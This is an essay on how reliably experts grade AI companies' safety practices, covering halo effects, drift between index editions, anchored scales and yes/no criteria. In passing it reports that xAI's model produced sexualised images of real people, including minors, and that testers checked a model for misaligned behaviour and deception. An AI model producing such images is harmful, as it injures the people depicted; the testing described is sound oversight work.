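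A rater who gives only Ds may be severe or may have graded weak companies, and the only way to tell is to compare other raters' grades for the same companies. Statistical methods can use this overlap to estimate severity and correct for it. Researchers have also measured rating errors in different ways. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained that researchers disagreed about how to define several of the standard criteria for rating quality, and disagreed even more about which statistics to use for them. A finding of "more central tendency" in one study may therefore not be comparable with the same finding in another.

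### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men on qualities like physique, intelligence and leadership, the ratings correlated more closely than he thought the qualities themselves could. He concluded that the officers had formed a general impression of each man and let it influence their rating of each quality. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

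Good qualities often go together. A company that takes safety seriously will probably both test its models carefully and protect its whistleblowers, and an accurate rater would give it high scores for both. Psychologists call this similarity true halo. Illusory halo is the extra similarity that comes from the rater's general impression of the company. Both produce the same pattern in the scores, which makes them difficult to tell apart.

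Illusory halo can make a rating look more reliable than it is. Suppose a company deserves a D (1.0) for protecting whistleblowers. Based on the evidence alone, one expert would give it a C (2.0) and another an F (0), so their average would be correct. Now suppose both experts think the company is careful and deserves a B (3.0) overall, and each settles halfway between the evidence and this impression, giving 2.5 and 1.5. The gap between their ratings has halved, but their average has risen from a D to a C.

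This happens only if the experts have the same impression. If the first expert admires the company and the second has no opinion of it, their grades are 2.5 and 0, and they disagree more than they would have without the halo effect. Supervisors in different departments may well form different impressions of a worker, but experts on AI safety are more likely to share an impression of a company because they read much of the same news about the same few companies and often know each other.

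Illusory halo has proved very hard to measure. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a critical review, found every major element of the traditional view of halo wrong or problematic, including the belief that halo always does harm. The review proposed a moratorium on using halo statistics to judge the quality of ratings in applied research, because nobody had found a dependable way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

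Some studies have even found that ratings of different qualities correlate less than the qualities themselves do. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) set out to explain these results in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*. Ordinary noise could be one cause, because it weakens correlations. If two qualities correlate at 0.9, and a single rater's scores for each have a reliability of 0.52 with unrelated errors, the scores will correlate at only 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47. A rater with this much noise could also have a strong halo and still produce a correlation well below 0.9. Neither a high nor a low correlation between criteria is therefore enough to show whether raters have a halo.

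### Halo in ratings of companies

The closest parallel to a shared reputation among AI companies comes from the business magazine *Fortune*'s annual survey of America's most admired companies, published since 1983. Respondents score large companies on nine qualities, such as innovation, product quality and management. *Assessing business performance* reports that Apple came first on all nine for many years, including social responsibility and long-term investment value, and suggests that respondents "just give their general impression nine times".

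Raters' general impression of a company seems to come largely from its financial performance. In *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's "Most Admired" Companies*, Brown and Perry (1994) found that a company's earlier financial results heavily influenced its ratings. In data from the 1991 survey, financial measures explained 55% of the variation in overall scores. They developed a method for removing this influence so that researchers could use the remainder as a measure of reputation.

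Later work suggests that the influence varies a great deal. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer repeated the analysis on newer surveys in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance* (2011) and found a far weaker relationship. In *The impact of prior firm financial performance on subsequent corporate reputation* (1996), Hammond and Slocum found that two financial measures explained only 12% to 14% of the variation in 149 companies' reputation scores. However, they used financial data from 1981 and 1986 to predict ratings from 1993, and respondents may have forgotten how a company was doing seven years earlier.

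Even a figure of 55% doesn't measure how much of the influence is a mistake. Companies may be profitable because their managers are good, in which case people are right to rate those managers highly. Removing everything that financial results can predict from the ratings would then also remove some of the truth. The ratings of soldiers had the same problem of separating true halo from illusory halo.

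An experiment can avoid the problem by changing the impression while keeping the facts the same. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes a series of experiments in which the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although the groups had actually done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change, a difference that only Staw's feedback could have caused.

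Rosenzweig thinks judgments of companies are especially prone to the halo effect because terms like "leadership" and "culture" are vague, so people fall back on something more concrete, usually financial results. In the late 1990s, commentators praised the network equipment maker Cisco for its strategy, acquisitions and attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, they criticised it for the same three things, although Rosenzweig thinks the company had hardly changed. He also warns that collecting more data doesn't help if all of it has the same bias. Adding experts to a panel likewise reduces the effect of personal impressions, but not the effect of an impression that every expert shares.

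Many criteria for AI companies are vague. The AI Safety Index, for example, includes an indicator on whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns, which outsiders can observe only indirectly. An expert who already thinks of a company as responsible or reckless could easily rely on that opinion where evidence is missing.

### Is there a halo in ratings of AI products and companies?

A bank's innovation laboratory checked its ratings of AI products for a halo effect. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* describes how a panel watched demonstrations of ten platforms for building AI agents and scored them on nine dimensions, including memory, planning and ease of use. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the scores on separate dimensions rise and fall together, was 0.98. Eight of the nine dimensions had a correlation of at least 0.93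 with the total score, while ease of use was much more independent, at 0.66.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* attributes the similarity of each product's scores across dimensions to a halo effect, because products with such different origins should not be equally good or bad at nearly everything. According to the paper, the panel had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine", and its scores depended as much on the quality of the presentation as on the product. The paper recommends that raters ask for separate evidence on each dimension and either score the dimensions in separate sessions or leave each one to a specialist group.

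A halo is a plausible explanation, but two others could contribute. Companies with more money and better engineers may actually make products that are better in every respect. The number of raters also seems to have varied from about three to ten per platform, so some platforms may have had stricter panels than others. A strict panel lowers all nine of a platform's scores together, which looks the same as a halo when only the averages are available.

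Grades in the AI Safety Index's six domains are about as closely related. With the summer 2026 letter grades converted to grade points, the correlations between the 15 pairs of domains average 0.85, and Cronbach's alpha is 0.97. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had the best score in every domain in the winter 2025 edition, much like Apple in the *Fortune* survey. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic led in five of the six.

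Grades for current harms are the exception. Their average correlation with grades in the other domains is 0.72, whereas those other grades correlate at 0.92 with each other. Without the top three companies, grades for current harms are almost unrelated to the other grades, with an average correlation of about 0.1, while grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing still correlate at 0.81 on average. (The remaining six companies all got an F for existential safety, so correlations can't be calculated for that domain.) Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for instance, both got an F for risk assessment but a C− for current harms.

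With so few companies, one or two different grades could change these figures a lot. Still, the experts may have relied less on their general impressions when grading current harms because they had test results to look at, as Rosenzweig's argument would predict. That domain has the most numerical evidence, and four of its nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour.

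There is a simpler explanation, though. A company can do well on a benchmark without publishing anything about how it manages risk, while most of the evidence in the other domains comes from what companies disclose. A company that publishes very little will get low grades in all of those domains, even from experts who have never heard of it. The similarity would then come mostly from the companies' secrecy, not from the experts' impressions.

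The published averages don't show which explanation is right. An analyst with the individual grades could learn more by checking whether an expert's grade for a company's governance predicts that expert's grade for its risk assessment better than it predicts a colleague's risk assessment grade. If it did, the expert probably had a personal halo. Averaging hides this because the experts' personal impressions partly cancel out. The institute also assigns experts to the domains they know best, which limits how many of a company's grades one person's impression can affect.

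Even the individual grades would not reveal halo from a reputation that all the experts know, because that reputation would also make different experts' grades more alike. Detecting this halo would take something like Staw's experiment. Two groups of experts could grade the same evidence about a fictional company, with one group told that the company has a good reputation and the other that it has a bad one. Whether raters can be trained to resist halo is a separate question, as is whether the training would work on people who have followed these companies for years.

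### Drift in examination marking

Raters can also change their standards over time. Most of the evidence on this drift comes from examinations, because examiners score many essays over many days and their employers keep the records.

Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied trained raters who scored the writing of more than 8,000 primary school pupils over seven days. At the end, the raters scored the first day's work again. Ten were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. A single estimate of each rater's severity for the whole week was therefore misleading about particular days.

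Raters can drift in different directions. Leckie and Baird's *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (2011) analysed England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds and found no significant overall trend towards stricter or more lenient marking, but individual markers' severity varied over time. Markers also tended to avoid the ends of the scale. Myford and Wolfe's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) followed examiners of the American Advanced Placement test in English literature and found that some became more or less accurate as the scoring went on, while others began to use the points on the scale differently.

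If raters drift in different directions, the average of a large group can stay much the same. Drift is more likely to move the average of a seven-expert panel, and more likely still in a domain with only three or four graders. But an AI company index involves far less scoring than a national examination. An expert on the summer 2026 panel who covered every domain gave 54 grades. Standards have little time to slip within a single edition, and examination boards have ways to catch drift during scoring. The greater risk for an index is that standards change between editions that are months apart.

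### Does a lower grade mean that a company got worse?

Seven of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index scored lower overall in the later one, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of the drops were small, such as OpenAI's from 2.31 to 2.28. The summary table shows this as a drop from a C+ to a C, although another passage in the same report still gives the company a C+. If five experts graded each domain, a single expert who lowered one of OpenAI's six grades by one letter would reduce its overall score by 1 / (5 × 6) = 0.033, enough to account for the whole 0.03 drop.

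The changes vary widely between domains. The table covers the same eight companies in both editions and leaves out Mistral, which joined the index in summer 2026.

| Domain | Indicators, winter and summer | Average, winter 2025 | Average, summer 2026 | Companies whose grade rose | Companies whose grade fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 and 6 | 1.70 | 1.11 | 1 | 6 |
| Current harms | 7 and 9 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 4 | 2 |
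| Safety frameworks | 4 and 4 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 and 4 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 and 4 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 2 | 5 |
| Information sharing | 10 and 10 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 2 | 6 |

The large falls are in domains that kept the same indicators, so new indicators don't explain the decline. The Future of Life Institute added only two, on safety incidents and military use, and both are in the current harms domain, where the average rose slightly.

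Changes in the panel are another possible cause. Two of the eight experts left after the winter edition and one new expert joined, so six people graded both times. The institute fairly calls the panel largely unchanged, but a small change can matter in a domain that few experts grade. In the winter edition, a domain needed only three graders. If a replacement for one of the three grades a full letter lower, every company's average in that domain falls by a third of a letter, for example from a C+ to a C.

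But the grades fell unevenly, and a stricter newcomer would have lowered all of them by about the same amount. The overall scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by 0.07 points or less, while those of xAI and DeepSeek fell by more than half a point. In risk assessment, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud went from a D to an F and Z.ai from a D+ to an F. The experts had little to read about these companies. The panel may have become less willing to give a company the benefit of the doubt when evidence was missing.

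The experts' comments on Chinese companies point in the same direction. In the winter edition, they praised several safety practices that Chinese law requires. The summer edition attributes the same companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to "independent safety leadership", and urges them to do more than follow the rules. This may mean that the experts now give less credit for complying with the law, but the published comments are anonymous and too brief to confirm this.

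The evidence also changed between editions, which makes the scores harder to compare. xAI answered the institute's survey for the winter edition and Meta did not, and the reverse was true in summer. Meta was the only company whose overall score rose, from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Answering the survey is an indicator under information sharing, and the answers give the experts more material in other domains. Some of the change probably came from the companies' conduct, since the experts also credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and criticised xAI because its model had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. The grades don't show how much of each company's change came from its conduct and how much from the survey.

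Finally, the experts may have raised their expectations on purpose. The summer grading sheets included new state laws in California, New York and Illinois as background, and AI models had become considerably more capable in the seven months between the two editions. An expert could reasonably give a C+ to tests that earned a B in 2025 because the models are now more dangerous. But readers who see a downward arrow next to a company's name will think the company got worse.

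The institute could measure how much its standard has moved by having its current experts regrade part of the previous edition's evidence, as Congdon and McQueen did with the first day's essays. It has already published the winter grading sheets. The experts might remember some of their old grades, so the newest member's grades would be especially useful. If the current panel gave Alibaba Cloud's 2025 evidence on risk assessment an F instead of the earlier panel's D, the company's fall in that domain would reflect a change in the grading.

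## Do scales with described levels make raters agree more?

If a publisher writes down what each grade means, experts have less room to apply different standards or to change their own between editions. Psychologists use the term "anchor" for a description or example attached to a point on a scale. Studies of job ratings have mostly found that anchors make little difference. Anchors have done better in studies of job interviews, which have more in common with the way experts grade AI companies.

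### How to build a behaviourally anchored scale

The best-known method comes from Smith and Kendall's *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), which describes scales for head nurses to use when rating other nurses. The points on each scale have examples of what one would expect from a nurse at that level. Psychologists now call this a behaviourally anchored rating scale, or BARS. Building one takes five steps:

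1. People who know the work choose the qualities to rate and write down concrete incidents that show good, average or poor performance on each.
2. A second group sorts the incidents back into the qualities without seeing where the first group put them.
3. The developers drop any incident that the second group did not sort consistently.
4. Judges score how good or bad the behaviour in each remaining incident is.
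5. The developers drop the incidents whose scores vary widely and place the others on the scale at their average score.

Suppose a publisher used this method for AI companies, with 20 experts to sort the incidents and five judges to score them from 1 to 5. In one incident, a company lets a government institute test a model before release. If 17 of the 20 experts put this under outside testing, the publisher keeps it. In another, a company publishes a tester's criticism of its model. If ten experts put this under outside testing and ten under openness, the publisher drops it.

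The judges then give the first incident scores of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is only 0.7, so the incident can serve as the anchor for level 4. A third incident, in which a company lets testers publish their results only after it has reviewed the text, gets 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Its average is 3, but the standard deviation is 2.0 and only one judge thinks it belongs at level 3, so the scale's developers drop it too.

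The method produces clear anchors by removing the incidents that experts disagree about. But companies will still do such things, and raters will have to score them. Smith and Kendall reported reliabilities above 0.97, but these measure how consistently judges placed the examples on the scale, not whether two head nurses would give the same nurse the same rating.

The original method would also need to change for AI ratings, where it is safer to write anchors about things that companies have documented. The original method let a head nurse who had never seen a nurse in the situation an anchor described estimate, from similar situations, what that nurse would do. Experts who make the same kind of estimate about an AI company may fall back on its reputation, which invites a halo effect.

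### Evidence from workplaces and interviews

The early reviews were discouraging. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975), in *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, found that these scales (BARS) did not dependably improve agreement between raters compared with simpler scales. Landy and Farr (1980), in *Performance Rating*, concluded that more than 30 years of research had hardly improved on the ordinary graphic scale, on which a rater marks a point between, say, "poor" and "excellent". They called for a halt to research on rating formats. Kingstrom and Bass (1981) reviewed studies comparing BARS with other formats and found few consistent differences between the formats and many weaknesses in the studies.

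Borman and Dunnette's *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975) isolates the effect of the anchors. Navy officers made ratings on anchored scales, on scales for the same qualities without the anchors, and on scales for general traits. The anchored scales produced slightly better ratings, but the format explained very little of the variation in their quality.

The gains may be this small because much of the improvement comes from choosing and defining the qualities to be rated, which can also be done for a scale without anchors. Another reason may be that two supervisors can use the same anchor for a 4 but base their ratings on different evidence.

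Interviewers who hear the same answers do have the same evidence. In *The Situational Interview* (1980), Latham, Saari and colleagues asked people what they would do in particular situations at work, and interviewers scored each answer against example answers prepared in advance. The interviewers' scores correlated at 0.76 for 49 hourly workers and at 0.79 for 63 foremen. Supervisors' ratings of overall job performance correlate at only 0.52 to 0.65, depending on the analysis. The example answers can't account for all of this difference, because the interviewers also asked everyone the same questions.

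Latham and colleagues' results also show why agreement and validity need separate evidence. The interviewers agreed at least as well about the foremen as about the hourly workers, but their scores correlated with ratings of job performance at only 0.30 for the foremen, compared with 0.46 for the hourly workers.

Later research gives some evidence that described levels improve validity. Taylor and Small (2002) pooled interview studies in *Asking Applicants What They Would Do Versus What They Did Do* and found that interviews about past behaviour predicted job performance better in studies that gave interviewers described levels for scoring the answers. The studies may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the scale.

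For ratings of teamwork, the main benefit of described levels seems to be that they save raters time. *The Comprehensive Assessment of Team Member Effectiveness* (Ohland, Loughry and colleagues, 2012) presents a short scale with described levels that students use to rate their teammates. It worked about as well as a much longer questionnaire, but this doesn't show that described levels make raters agree more.

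The favourable interview results come from raters who all had the same evidence and scored one narrow question at a time, using anchors written for it. Experts on the AI Safety Index also all see the same evidence, but each of their grades covers a whole domain, often with many pages of material. Anchors for a single practice, such as outside testing, would probably help them more than anchors for an entire domain, although this means splitting the domain into more criteria.

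### How AI ratings describe their levels

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives its experts a one-line description of each letter grade. In summer 2025, the descriptions for risk assessment were about confidence that a company would detect dangerous abilities in its models. By summer 2026, the institute had completely rewritten them. The table shortens both versions.

| Grade | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
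|---|---|---|
| A | Very high confidence of detection in time to prevent harm | Comprehensive tests, independent review, no potential for serious harm |
| B | High confidence | Robust tests, limited external review, serious harms well controlled |
| C | Moderate confidence, with concerning gaps | Partial tests, little external input, serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | Low confidence | Fragmented tests, no external review, serious harms poorly controlled |
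| F | No credible basis for detection | No credible assessment, serious harms uncontrolled |

The 2025 descriptions are easy to understand, but each expert has to set their own standard, so two people can read the same test results and come away with different levels of confidence. One reviewer, writing about the leading companies, had "very low confidence" that anyone was detecting dangerous capabilities in time. If the descriptions are applied literally, that is a D at best, yet Anthropic's average for the domain was 2.5, a C+. Either other experts gave Anthropic much higher grades, or this reviewer didn't apply the descriptions literally.

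The 2026 descriptions are more specific, but each one combines several qualities, and a company can match a B on one and a D on another. Some terms are also ambiguous. "External review" could mean only that outside experts check a company's own tests, or it could also include tests that outsiders run themselves. On the first reading, all nine companies would match the description of a D on this point, because the grading sheets list such checks as a separate indicator and record none at any of them. On the second, OpenAI might match a B, because it named five organisations that had tested GPT-5.5.

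Another problem is that the phrases about serious harm describe how dangerous a model is, not how well the company assessed it. For example, Meta reported that its model Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers before Meta added safeguards. One expert might reward Meta for finding and reporting the danger, while another might lower its grade because the danger exists. The phrases are almost the same as those the institute used in summer 2025 to grade a different domain, current harms.

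The new wording also makes grades harder to compare over time. Google DeepMind got a C− for risk assessment in summer 2025 and a C+ a year later, but the experts used a different definition of a C each time.

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung propose a scale for grading companies' safety frameworks from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They define its six tiers by asking three things:

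- how fully a framework satisfies a criterion, such as credibility or robustness
- how much room it leaves for improvement
- whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes

Grading a framework by the effort behind it and by its room for improvement can lead to different grades, because a company may put enormous effort into a framework that still needs a lot of work. The room for improvement also depends on what an expert considers ideal. Alaga and colleagues mention that an ideal framework might forbid training the most advanced models until someone could formally verify that they were safe. An expert with that ideal would think almost every part of today's frameworks needed to change, while one who compared them with other companies' frameworks could see much less to fix.

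Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may struggle to tell the tiers apart, especially in the middle. They also note that their rubric lacks sample commitments, which Smith and Kendall's method would supply.

For SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues use the same general wording for every criterion:

| Score | How well the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned at all |
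| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no details |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with limited information |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with decent information |
| 75% | Well addressed, with substantial detail |
| 90% | Excellently addressed, with comprehensive detail |
| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard |

The bottom of the scale is clearest, because two people can usually agree on whether a document mentions something. Higher up, they have to distinguish "limited" from "decent" information, which helps explain why the difference between 25% and 50% is not always clear. The longer descriptions also refer to how complete a company's "implementation" appears, although the researchers read only the frameworks.

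Each criterion has a checklist, which makes the general wording more concrete. For example, a company has to state in its framework the maximum risk it will accept in each area, which it may do by describing a scenario. Stelling and colleagues also give lower scores to phrases such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments. But a checklist with two or three items doesn't define which combination earns 25% and which earns 50%.

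Two sets of published scores for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework give some evidence of how stable the scores are. The summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index reproduced the first set, SaferAI's scores from June 2025. Stelling and colleagues later published the second.

| Dimension | June 2025 | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 26% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 21% |
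| Risk treatment | 40% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 49% |
| Overall | 36% | 34% |

The overall score hardly changed, but its parts changed more and partly cancelled each other out. Anthropic's score for risk modelling (working out how a model could cause harm) fell from 41% to no more than 29%.

Anthropic's conduct can't explain this, since the document was the same. One possible cause is that SaferAI made some criteria stricter. In June 2025, one criterion required a company to define the level of risk it would accept for most risks, but the later version requires this for all risks. The researchers also rechecked other companies' scores for consistency whenever one company updated its framework. This may well make the ranking fairer, but a company's score can then change because of what its competitors publish.

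SaferAI already has much of the material for better anchors. Anthropic scored 75% on whether a company has a senior executive responsible for risk, because its framework describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% because their frameworks only mention a related role. A new rater would learn more from these examples than from the labels "partially addressed" or "well addressed". A second group could sort and score the passages SaferAI has published, as in Smith and Kendall's method.

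### A worked scale for outside testing

The scale below rates only how much testing by outsiders a company has documented for its main model before releasing it to the public. Its examples come from the grading sheets of the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index. A company gets the highest level at which it meets that level's requirement and the requirements of all lower levels.

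| Level | What the company has documented | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No outside testing before release | Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none for GLM-5 |
| 1 | Outside testing, but without naming the testers | Google DeepMind mentioned unnamed testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | At least one named tester and the risks it examined | Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and misaligned behaviour |
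| 3 | A named tester used a version with safeguards removed or switched off | Google DeepMind switched off safety filters for testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | A tester published its own report on the tests | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on OpenAI's o3 |

This is only a draft. A publisher would still need a second group to sort the examples and judges to score them. The judges might disagree with the order. For example, some may think a tester's freedom to publish matters more than access to a model without safeguards.

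The anchored scale should lead experts to the same score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind named three outside testers, which examined four kinds of risk, and gave at least one of them more than two weeks of continuous access. But the company wrote the public summary of their findings itself. Using the Safety Index's 2026 descriptions, one expert could call this "limited external review", which fits a B, and another could call it "little external input", which fits a C. On the anchored scale, both should choose level 3, because testers had a version without the filters and the grading sheet lists only the company's own summary. They may still disagree about how good a level 3 is, but they can give the same score without resolving that disagreement.

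Meta's Muse Spark is harder to rate. Meta named eight outside organisations and said that the highest level of access it gave was to a version without safety training or filters. Four of the eight, including Deloitte and SecureBio, worked on biological risks, which included helping to design tests and interpret the results. The grading sheet doesn't list which organisations got the version without safeguards. If only those four did, a rater who counts them as outside testers would choose level 3, but another might think they were too closely involved in Meta's own testing and choose level 2.

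The institute's definitions don't resolve this. In summer 2025, its indicator for outside testing excluded "collaborative testing arrangements". The 2026 definition is instead based on how independent the testers were, including whether they chose their own methods and could publish freely. A publisher could add a rule about organisations that help a company with its own tests, and raters would then agree about Muse Spark, but the next unusual arrangement would probably need another rule. Raters also have to learn these rules, and reading the scale may not be enough.

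Agreement between raters would not make the scale valid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gets a level 2 because the grading sheet doesn't mention that outside testers had a version without safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute could read the model's full written reasoning, which may be more useful for detecting deception than switching off a filter. Two raters could both place Google DeepMind a level above Anthropic even if Anthropic's testers were better able to find the most serious problems. The scale also doesn't measure how skilled the testers were or whether the company acted on what they found.

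### Anchors go out of date

Companies' testing changed a lot between the two editions. For their main models in summer 2025, Meta would have been at level 0 and Google DeepMind at level 1. A year later, Google DeepMind was at level 3 and Meta at level 2 or 3. If a publisher in 2025 had made naming a tester the top level, only Anthropic and OpenAI would have reached it. By 2026, four companies would have reached it, and the scale could no longer have shown differences between them. The other five companies in the 2026 edition would all have been at level 0.

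A practice can also become less informative while remaining just as common. In summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported results on hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges, so they would have made a reasonable anchor for testing a model's hacking ability. By the time it tested Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that the newest models had "saturated" nearly all such tests, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to measure much further progress. A company that runs the same puzzles in 2026 therefore learns less from them than it did in 2025.

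Laws can also make an anchor obsolete. Hiring an independent auditor might deserve a high level in 2026, but Illinois will require the largest developers to do so starting in 2028.

Publishers therefore have to revise their anchors, and how they do so affects comparisons over time. If companies begin to let testers publish without approval, a publisher could add a level 5 for this practice. A company at level 4 that still required approval would stay there, and its earlier scores would still be comparable with new ones. If the publisher instead made the practice a requirement for level 4, the same company would drop to level 3 without having changed anything.

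## Do detailed rubrics and yes/no criteria make graders agree?

Besides describing the points on a scale, a publisher has to decide how many things raters score and how many points each scale has. In holistic scoring, a rater weighs all the evidence and gives one overall judgement. In analytic scoring, the rater scores separate criteria, and a formula usually combines them. Either kind of score can be graded or yes/no, and assessments of AI companies use all four combinations:

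| | Yes/no | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | Illinois auditors will say whether a developer "substantially complied" with the law | AI Safety Index experts give one letter for each domain |
| Many separate judgements | The Transparency Index has 100 indicators | SaferAI scores 65 criteria from 0% to 100% |

Most of the evidence on detailed rubrics and yes/no criteria comes from schools and universities. Splitting a judgement into parts tends to raise agreement somewhat. Yes/no criteria also raise agreement, but part of that gain arises because graders with only two options agree more often by chance.

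### One overall judgement or many

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two ways of grading the same four 12-year-olds learning English. Thirteen teachers graded one assignment at a time over a semester and then gave each pupil an overall grade from A to F. The other 11 received all 16 texts at once and gave only an overall grade. Teachers in the first group agreed on 66% of overall grades (kappa 0.60), compared with 46% in the second group (kappa 0.41).

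The correlations between teachers' rankings were 0.97 and 0.94, so teachers in each group put the pupils in nearly the same order. They disagreed mainly about how good the work had to be for a particular grade, which matters a great deal when publishing letter grades. But the study had only four pupils, and the first group had a whole semester to get used to their work. That group also graded each assignment separately, whereas raters of AI companies would grade each practice separately.

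Other comparisons have found smaller differences. Jönsson and colleagues compared the two approaches in English and mathematics courses and found analytic grading only slightly better, according to *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024). *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) cites research that found no significant difference in objectivity, although there are few such studies and they are hard to compare.

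Medical educators have compared checklists of specific steps with global ratings of a trainee's whole performance. In a 2015 review, Ilgen and colleagues found that global ratings by experts performed well, possibly because an experienced doctor notices when a trainee completes every step but does so clumsily or in the wrong order. Raters of AI companies rarely have this advantage because they read documents instead of watching the work.

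The Future of Life Institute could try the first group's method and still let its experts decide how to weight the evidence. Each expert would grade every indicator in a domain before choosing the domain grade. The institute could then see whether two experts disagreed about a company's conduct or only about which parts of it mattered most. This would take more work, since an expert who covered every domain would give 333 indicator grades on top of the current 54 domain grades.

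### A rubric is not enough

In 2007 Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that a rubric can improve reliability if it is analytic, specific to the topic, and comes with examples or rater training. Jönsson and Balan point out that most of the assessments in that review still fell below the threshold for acceptable reliability. A later review by Brookhart and Chen was more optimistic about rubrics with clear criteria and levels, used by raters with enough training.

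Agreement also seems to depend on who does the scoring. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) describes one study in which two of its authors graded 100 student speeches with a reliability of 0.96. In another, 25 raters scored 75 pieces of student work with a kappa of only 0.41, below the acceptable level of 0.70. The two coefficients measure different things, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the published agreement figures for AI companies, which also come from the teams that wrote the criteria.

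Experienced raters can also fail to notice that they disagree. Sollerman (2026), in *How Raters Differ*, had six mathematics teachers score 74 students' oral examinations with a shared analytic rubric. The teachers received written instructions but did not discuss the rubric or practise together. They seldom gave exactly the same score, often because they differed in how well a student had to perform to reach a given level, yet they reported high confidence even where agreement was low. Live conversations are probably harder to score than documents, but an expert's confidence in a company's grade is still not good evidence that another expert would give the same one.

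Splitting a rating into separate criteria doesn't make the difficult judgements easier. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors scored each student research proposal on 36 criteria, and they agreed least about the content, such as the motivation and methodology. Raters of AI companies can easily agree on whether a company has published a safety framework, but they will find it much harder to agree on whether the framework's danger thresholds are low enough, even if that question is a separate criterion.

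### Why yes/no criteria raise agreement

Suppose the quality of companies' practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Rater A says yes to anything above 50, while the stricter rater B says yes only above 60. They disagree about the 10% of companies between 50 and 60. If they use five letter grades instead, and B sets each of the four boundaries 10 points higher than A does, they disagree about the companies in four such gaps, or 40% of the total.

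| | Yes/no | Five letter grades |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A's boundaries | 50 | 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| Rater B's boundaries | 60 | 30, 50, 70, 90 |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 60% |
| A's average score, as a share of the maximum | 50% | 50% |
| B's average score, as a share of the maximum | 40% | 40% |

Exact agreement is much higher with yes/no scores, but rater B's average is 10 points lower on both scales. The raters disagree less often on the yes/no scale, but the company loses a whole point in each disagreement instead of a single letter grade. A high agreement rate on yes/no criteria therefore doesn't show that the raters are equally strict.

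The same thing happens with real exam marks. *Assessing Learning Outcomes in Middle-Division Classical Mechanics* (2016) reports a kappa of 0.23 for the exact scores on a physics test. When the researchers grouped the same scores into two-point intervals, kappa rose to 0.47, and with four-point intervals to 0.64.

Extra levels are especially troublesome if nobody has described them. Annotators scoring essays in *ICLE++* (2026) could give half points, which caused most of their disagreement. They asked for a description of each half-point score. A publisher that can't write such a description should probably remove the level.

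Raters agree more in substance only if they put the boundary between scores in the same place, and narrow questions can help them do so. Wang and colleagues chose yes/no indicators for their study of the White House promises partly because narrower criteria leave less to the scorer's judgement. One promise was to "empower" trust and safety teams. To award the point, the scorers looked for a named team and for documents showing that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. This criterion is much clearer than the original promise, but two scorers could still disagree about whether a team's resources are adequate.

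### What yes/no criteria leave out

Yes/no criteria most obviously lose information about partial compliance. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk they would accept. A demanding yes/no criterion would give all of them a no, including any that had partly defined that limit. A more lenient one would give the same point for a single relevant sentence as for a complete definition.

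Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no indicators are "potentially reductive" and suggest that several of them can add up to a finer scale. The Transparency Index already does this in places. A developer could earn one point for describing its model's limitations, another for demonstrating them and a third if outsiders had evaluated them. The critics at EleutherAI called these "virtual levels" and objected that they give extra weight to any topic with several questions. A publisher can avoid this by giving each topic one point and dividing it among the questions. A company that described and demonstrated its model's limitations, but had no outside evaluation, would then get two thirds of a point, and raters would still only have to answer three yes/no questions.

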